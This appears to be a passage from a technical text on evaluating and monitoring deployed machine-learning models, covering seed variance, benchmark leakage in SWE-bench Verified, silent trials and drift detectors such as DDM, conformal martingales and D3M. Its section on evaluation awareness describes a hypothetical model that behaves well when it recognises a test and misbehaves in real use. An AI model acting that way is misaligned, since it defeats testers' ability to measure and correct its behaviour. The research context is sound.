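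In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. How much the standard deviation grew depended on the stress test. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings, it was about twice that on ordinary images of the same kinds of objects.

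In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on held-out text. The stress test used sentences that mention one person by profession and whose wording determines the answer. For each profession, the researchers measured how much a model's answer changed with the pronoun's gender, and compared this with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the random seeds used in training. It was almost unrelated to held-out accuracy, so a model could be accurate without relying strongly on stereotypes.

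Later work confirmed that seeds matter more under distribution shift, though the effect is sometimes small. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 1,000 image classifiers and estimated how much their accuracy varied, excluding the noise of a finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on the original distribution and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. In a separate experiment with smaller images, picking the seeds with the best test scores hardly helped, because the top quarter of runs on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

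Miller and colleagues, however, found that across many datasets, models with higher ordinary accuracy were also more accurate after a shift. The relation was almost perfectly linear once they had rescaled the accuracies, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a recreated version of a popular image dataset. This is compatible with D'Amour's finding, because Miller's models ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour's had almost equal scores. Even when the fit is close over a wide range, models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ after a shift.

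The relation also has exceptions, such as the tumour images. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where models with higher accuracy on ordinary held-out data did worse after a shift. In such cases, choosing the model with the best held-out score would discard the most robust ones.

Larger language models may be less sensitive to the random seed used in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the word predictions of larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. But models that make similar predictions on average may still perform differently on a stress test.

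Testing for underspecification requires many training runs, and someone has to anticipate what might go wrong. Passing one stress test is also little evidence that a model will pass others, since D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between them. Removing an unwanted dependence does not necessarily reduce accuracy. For example, one model that predicted kidney injury relied on the timing of laboratory tests to a degree that varied with the random seed, but a version trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out patients.

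### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A test score can also be misleading if the training data contained the answers, a problem called leakage. Rubachev and colleagues found leakage in 11 of their 100 datasets. The causes included near-duplicate cases and unsuitable splits.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, had leaked answers and faulty tests. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 public software projects. A language model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had created in 2024.

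OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem to look for signs that they had been trained on it. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. This method can show that a model was trained on a problem but can't rule it out, because a model may benefit from training on a solution without being able to recite it.

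OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name the description didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. The remaining flawed problems, 5.1% of the 138, had various other faults.

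The figure of 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, which were ones that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions cause such failures, so they are more common in this group than in the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share of flawed problems would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The real share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the problems that models pass. Some of these may have unfair tests that a model passes because it has memorized the original fix, and most tests that accept wrong solutions would also be in this group.

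Leaked answers can also help a model pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning contained information about that parameter from a later version of the software. A higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the answers. If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems without leaked information, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

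Such audits take a lot of work. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, about a quarter of the benchmark, for a total of more than 800 reviews. Expert review can also miss faults, as it did when three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI included it in 2024.

### When a model can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in tests than in real use if it can tell them apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it does, its test results do not represent its behaviour in use.

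Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of tests and 80% of real cases, and misbehaves in 5% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 20% of tests as real and misbehaves in 5% of those, so testers measure a misbehavior rate of 1%. In real use it classifies 80% of cases as real, so the rate is 4%.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models had to classify 1,000 transcripts as one or the other. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In all six models it studied, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

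Neither result shows that models act on the distinction. A probe might pick up differences in style or format that do not affect the model's behaviour. Counting how often models mention being tested, however, underestimates how often they recognise a test. According to *EvalDetectBench*, models that do not write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but they may still be aware of it.

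The UK's AI Security Institute measures both whether models mention unprompted that they are being tested and whether they can detect a test when asked. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares tests with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, a programming agent. These records allow a more realistic comparison. But some dangerous behaviour can occur only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in practice, so a model may recognise the test from the task itself.

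### Checking the objective and running silently

None of these tests checks whether the label is the right thing to predict. *AI as an intervention* recommends choosing what a medical model should predict by starting from the patient outcomes it is meant to improve. Developers can then compare the label with another measure of the same goal. This kind of check exposed the health-care algorithm's use of cost as its label.

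If no second measure exists, experts can create one by reviewing a sample of cases. Suppose that, among patients with the same score, 20% of one group and 30% of another need extra care. Reviewing 400 records from each group would estimate this ten-point gap with a standard error of three points. The review takes expert time, and it misses errors that appear in both the records and the label, such as an illness that nobody diagnosed.

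A model can also go through a silent trial before anyone acts on its predictions. It makes predictions as patients arrive, but staff do not see them. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is due to a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages and in which kidney was blocked, as well as a change in the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial data.

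A silent trial tests the whole system under working conditions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using it to check for missing data and delays, and to count how often the model is run on patients it was not designed for. For language models, real requests also lack the artificial cues of a test. Silent trials work less well for agents, because what an agent encounters next depends on its earlier actions, and the trial would have to simulate the results of those actions.

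The main drawback of a silent trial is the time it takes. The trial in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* ran for six months at a children's hospital and covered 1,052 admissions. If an outcome affects 2% of patients, there would be only 21 cases among them, and a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. American hospitals typically also need an ethics review and a formal decision on whether the system is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. A 2026 review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found no formal guidance and large differences in reporting, which can make results from different trials hard to compare.

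A silent trial, like a held-out test, cannot reveal a bad label if it scores predictions against that label. Staff do not see the predictions during a silent trial, so it also cannot show whether they would ignore correct warnings or trust wrong ones. To find out whether the model helps patients, hospitals have to let staff use it and compare the results with ordinary care, ideally in a randomised trial.

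## Monitoring a model in use

A trial measures a model's accuracy on cases from one period. Both the cases and the computer systems that supply the model's inputs can change afterwards, so developers need to keep checking the model's accuracy while it is in use. How well they can do this depends mainly on how soon they learn the true outcomes and for how many cases.

### Detecting a rise in the error rate

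When outcomes are available, a monitor can count the model's mistakes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), a widely used rule from 2004, updates the count after every labelled case. If a share $p_i$ of the first $i$ predictions were wrong, the standard error of that share is $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. DDM stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point at which $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. It issues a warning when

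$$p_i+s_i\ \ge\ p_{\min}+2s_{\min},$$

and an alarm when the sum reaches $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$. The cases that arrive between the warning and the alarm can then serve to train a replacement.

Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 cases. The standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so the warning limit is 11.9% and the alarm limit is 12.8%. If the error rate then jumps to 15%, the running average rises slowly because it still includes the 1,000 earlier cases. The warning typically comes after about 250 more cases and the alarm after about 700. If the model had already handled 10,000 cases before the jump, the alarm would come after about 1,400. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), a method from 2007, reduces this delay. It keeps a window of recent cases, compares the older part with the newer part at many dividing points, and discards the older part when the two averages differ by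 more than chance would explain.

Any such detector has to trade false alarms against delay. For a single test of whether the error rate has risen from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the number of labelled cases needed is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 .$$

Here $z_\alpha$ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and $z_\beta$ on the accepted risk of missing a real rise. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, $z_\alpha=1.645$ and $z_\beta=0.842$. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% then takes about 250 cases.

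| Error rate rises from 10% to | Cases needed, 5% false alarms | Cases needed, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 160 |
| 15% | 250 | 600 |
| 12% | 1,470 | 3,600 |

Waiting for outcomes adds to this delay. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel, where labels become available only after 37 days. If the company labels ten cases a day, it needs 25 days of customers to detect a rise from 10% to 15%, and the last of those labels arrives 62 days after the change.

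### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one test on one batch of data. A team that repeats the test every week on new cases has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year ($1-0.95^{52}$), even if nothing has changed. If the team instead retests all the data collected so far after every new case, always at the 5% level, it is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

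Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by treating monitoring as a series of bets. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard version and extends it. The monitor first scores each labelled case by how unusual it is, for example by the distance between the prediction and the outcome. It then computes a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the process has not changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the model has got worse, large errors become more common, so small p-values appear too often.

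The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each case by

$$h(p)=1+\epsilon\,(p-0.5),$$

where it must choose $\epsilon$ from −1, 0 and 1 before it sees $p$. With $\epsilon=-1$ it bets on small p-values, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. While nothing has changed, the average factor is exactly 1, so the game is fair. The alarm goes off when the money reaches some limit $c$.

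The chance that the monitor ever reaches $c$ units by luck is at most $1/c$. Suppose it stops betting as soon as it has $c$ units, and let $q$ be the chance that it ever gets there. Its average final wealth is at least $qc$. In a fair game without debt, that average can't exceed the one unit it started with, so $q\le 1/c$. If the alarm is set at 20 units, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% over the model's whole life, no matter how often anyone checks.

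Such a monitor can also detect a change quickly. Suppose that after a change every error is larger than the median of the earlier ones. A monitor that bets on small p-values then gains about 24% per case and reaches 20 units after about 14 cases. But a monitor that had bet this way from the start would have almost nothing left when the change came. Before the change, each case multiplies its money by 1 on average, but because gains and losses compound, a typical run loses about 4% per case. Prinster and colleagues therefore use a strategy that spreads the money over the three bets and keeps redistributing it.

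The standard version reacts to any change in the process, including harmless ones. WATCH tolerates a mild covariate shift by reweighting the earlier cases so that their inputs resemble the current ones. A second martingale uses only the inputs. One set of simulated data can be read as sepsis prediction from age alone. A shift towards younger adults caused no alarm, because the training data covered them well, but a shift towards patients much older than those in the training data did cause one. WATCH also raised an alarm when the relation between age and outcome changed, as it might if a new microbe were especially dangerous to children. The input-only martingale did not raise an alarm in that case, which indicated that the cause was a concept shift.

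The theory for the weighted version is more fragile than the argument about fair bets. It depends on getting the weights right, and earlier versions of the paper left out a necessary assumption, which the researchers had to correct. Both methods also need an outcome for every case they test, so they solve the problem of repeated checking but don't shorten the 37-day wait.

### Comparing inputs while outcomes are missing

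Inputs are available immediately, so many teams monitor those instead. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For a single numerical input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of old and new cases that fall below each value and finds the largest gap between them. With 1,000 old cases and 1,000 new ones, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level.

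Images and medical records have many inputs, and testing each one separately brings back the problem of repeated tests. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 inputs, the level for each test falls from 5% to 0.16%, and the gap needed to detect a change with 1,000 cases grows from 6 points to 8.5.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing image data before testing it for shift. They altered two standard sets of small images, for example by adding noise or removing part of one class, and varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of new images, from 10 to 10,000. Some methods compressed each image to 32 numbers. Another trained a "domain classifier" to tell old images from new ones and checked whether it did better than chance. Running the tests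 on the outputs of a classifier that already sorted the images into their classes worked best overall. Its success fits the theory for label shift, but it also worked well on many other kinds of shift. It did less well in later tests with subtler shifts.

A statistically significant difference may still be harmless. With 10,000 cases on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a gap of only 2 percentage points, so a busy service will get alarms about changes that hardly affect its predictions. Leest and colleagues cite studies of companies in which measures of input drift correlated only weakly with lost performance.

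The opposite error is harder to fix, because unlabelled data cannot reveal a pure concept shift. Such a shift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, and the model's predictions and stated confidence depend only on the inputs, so their distribution stays the same too. A test that uses only these quantities and has a 5% false-alarm rate will detect the shift 5% of the time, however many cases it uses.

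### Estimating accuracy under stated assumptions

Under pure label shift, the share of cases a model flags shows how common the outcome has become, as in the clinic with fewer sick patients. When there are several possible outcomes, the calculation uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each outcome for each true one. This matrix must be invertible. The result can also be used to estimate the model's current error rate.

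Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, and 10% of patients are sick. It then flags 12.5% of all patients and misclassifies 6.5%. If it later flags 20% of patients, we would estimate from the same two rates that 20% are sick and that the error rate is 8%, only slightly higher than before.

But a faulty sensor that makes healthy patients look ill could also cause the rise in flags. The share of sick patients may then still be 10%, in which case the model must now be flagging 13% of the healthy, and its error rate is 14%. Someone who sees only the flags can't tell which of the two has happened.

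Other methods estimate the error rate from the model's confidence. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the old labelled cases, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of them. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 18% of new cases, the estimated error rate is 18%. This works if confidence is related to accuracy in the same way as before. If the model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, the estimate will be too low.

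Another check is to compare several models that fit the old data equally well. For a yes-or-no question, whenever two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of new cases, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. Models that agree can still both be wrong, because they may have learned the same mistake.

### D3M and what its alarms mean

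Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn disagreement into a monitor named D3M. It works in three steps:

1. The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class. Averaging over this distribution gives the prediction that people use, and random draws from it give alternative predictions.
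2. They draw many batches from held-out data of the original kind. For each batch they generate a number of alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main one.
3. In use, D3M computes the same figure for a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the figure is at or above, say, the 90th percentile of those from the second step.

After launch, this method requires no outcomes, access to the training data or further training, so a hospital could run it without storing earlier patients' records.

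The guarantee applies to an idealised version, which searches all models that do well on the old data for the one that disagrees most with the model in use. The guarantee covers only yes-or-no predictions and assumes that the relation between input and outcome has not changed. If none of these models disagrees more with the model in use on the new inputs than on the old ones, the chance of an alarm stays close to the chosen level, here 10%, and any excess over that level shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the highest disagreement is clearly larger on the new inputs, a big enough batch will probably trigger the alarm.

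D3M can miss a shift that falls between these cases. One alternative may disagree with the main model more on the new inputs than on the old ones, while another disagrees even more on the old ones. The highest disagreement then doesn't rise, so D3M detects the shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms, whatever the batch size. A more accurate main model makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives match its performance.

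The inference from disagreement to lost accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. Its proof that a rise in disagreement implies a rise in error requires the disagreement rate to grow by at least $2(\kappa+\varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new data and $\varepsilon$ is the main model's error on the old data. But the disagreement rate is the probability of an event, so it can't change by more than the total variation distance, which is at most $\kappa$. The condition therefore can never hold when the two distributions differ. An alarm from D3M is evidence that the training data do not determine how to classify the new cases, but the main model may still be classifying them correctly.

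Nguyen and colleagues used three datasets on which models are known to lose accuracy: heart-disease records from other hospitals, a recreated set of test photographs, and tissue images from another hospital. The table gives the share of batches in which each method raised an alarm, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs. A method that guessed at random would raise an alarm in 10% of batches.

| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photographs, 10 | Photographs, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
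|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Test on model outputs | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |

Detectron also measures disagreement, but it requires the original training data and must retrain models on the new inputs. D3M does about as well with much less effort, but its results vary a lot. With 20 heart patients, its average detection rate was 25%, lower than with 10, and the standard deviation over ten runs was 28 percentage points. The two methods that test only for a shift almost entirely missed the one in the photographs. One of them was the test on model outputs that had come out best in 2018.

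The D3M figures come from settings that kept false alarms on unshifted data below 10%. One of those settings controls how varied the alternative predictions are, and a bad choice can make D3M raise an alarm on everything. Even when the 10% limit holds, it applies to a single check, so a hospital that ran D3M every week could expect up to five false alarms a year.

The researchers trained a model on general medical ward patients from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The data shifted in later half-years, but the model lost little or no accuracy, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they instead trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on increasingly older groups, accuracy fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

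### A changed population or a broken pipeline

An input can shift because the world has changed or because the software that records it has failed. In the streaming example, the recorded number of songs played might fall because customers are losing interest, in which case more of them will cancel. It might also fall because the system failed to match customers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. In that case, customers are as loyal as before, but the model receives wrong inputs.

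Leest and colleagues show that standard ways of estimating accuracy without labels depend on what has changed. Importance weighting assumes the population has changed. Optimal transport, as used here, pairs each new case with an old labelled one and carries over its outcome, which assumes only the recorded inputs have changed. They simulated both kinds of change and compared the estimates with the model's actual F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and runs from 0 to 1.

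| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, the method's estimate was less accurate than assuming that the model's performance had not changed.

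Their own method recreates both changes, the data fault and the shift in other inputs, on old data with known outcomes. If customers' ages are now missing from 60% of records, the method deletes ages from 60% of the old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights the old records so that inputs unaffected by the fault, such as country, have the same distribution as today. The model's accuracy on these altered records is an estimate of its current accuracy. Repeating the test without deleting the ages shows how much accuracy a repair would recover.

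Across 12 public datasets with missing values, this method estimated the F1 score with an average error of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting, 12.2 for optimal transport and 4.8 for assuming no change. It was usually the best method, though not on every dataset and measure. All the faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the method received correct information about which faults had occurred. Its errors grew when that information omitted some of the faults.

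A simulated 12-week run of the streaming model shows why it helps to estimate the effect of a fault as well as its size. In week 6 the system failed to match many customers to their profiles, but repairing this would have gained little. A changed code for payment types looked less dramatic but did more damage. In week 12, restoring an outdated set of listening records would even have lowered the F1 score. The method also failed seriously in week 8, missing a sharp drop in performance when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled from the week before.

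### What organisations find difficult

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of monitoring problems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The survey is especially relevant to generative AI, such as chatbots, but many of the problems also affect older kinds of model.

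Two of the main difficulties were detecting drift and working without ground truth. Outcomes often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. With a chatbot, there may be no reference answer to judge a reply against. Workshop participants also lacked agreed baselines and thresholds, so they did not know how large a change should lead to action, and some had no plan for what to do after an alarm. In large systems, the logs are scattered over many components and can contain personal data that a company may not share.

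Asking users does not easily fill the gap. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Such surveys have the same weakness as the vaccine surveys, because whether people respond depends on how satisfied they are, which is what the survey is trying to measure.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published descriptions, but did not measure how common each problem is or test any remedy. Their findings still suggest that better detectors alone would not be enough, because a team with no baseline, no labelled cases and no agreed response can't do much with an accurate alarm.

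### From logging to switching off

Before launch, a team can write down the model's normal error rate, the largest increase the team will accept and who will respond to an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a similar plan for vehicles and other safety-critical machines. It covers the immediate response to an alert, an assessment of its effects and the repair. The plan also needs explicit operating limits. For example, a car built for Europe should treat a Chinese traffic sign as outside its limits instead of choosing the closest European sign.

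For every case, the log should contain the inputs exactly as the model received them, the prediction, the model's version and threshold, and what people did in response. Without a record of their response, a warning that led to successful treatment looks like a false alarm. For each input, the log should also show whether the system found the matching record, which values were missing before it filled them in, how old the data were and which version of the software processed them. Leest and colleagues point out that common data tools already provide much of this information.

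If outcomes do not arrive by themselves, the team still needs to label some cases. The most important are a random sample of all cases, including those the model did not flag. A hospital that reviews only flagged patients learns how many alerts were false but not how many sick patients the model missed. A second, targeted sample can find problems sooner. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the model's accuracy on them. This sample contains too many unusual cases, so the team has to reweight it before estimating the overall error rate from it.

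Different signals call for different responses:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| An input outside the operating limits | Pass that case to a person |
| Missing, outdated or wrongly converted data | Repair the fault, starting with the one that costs most accuracy |
| A shift in inputs or predictions without a known fault | Label a random sample of new cases immediately |
| A higher error rate on labelled cases | Compare the model with the available fallback |

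The fallback might be an older model, a simple rule or a person's judgement. Suppose its error rate is 14%, while the model's is 10% when it works and 30% when it has failed. Falling back when the model still works adds 4 errors per 100 cases, and keeping a model that has failed adds 16. Falling back therefore reduces expected errors once the chance of failure exceeds $4/(4+16)$, or 20%. Reaching that threshold takes much weaker evidence than a statistical test at the 5% level would normally require, and a team may have it weeks before the labels arrive. If some errors are more harmful than others, the calculation should weight errors by their harm instead of counting them equally.

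Sometimes the alerts are the problem, as when the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis model in April 2020. A team can then hide the predictions but keep the model running in the background, to keep collecting the labelled cases it needs to retrain the model or decide whether to show the predictions again. It takes about 280 labelled cases to show that an error rate has fallen from 15% back to 10%, with the same 5% risk of a wrong conclusion and 80% chance of detecting the fall.
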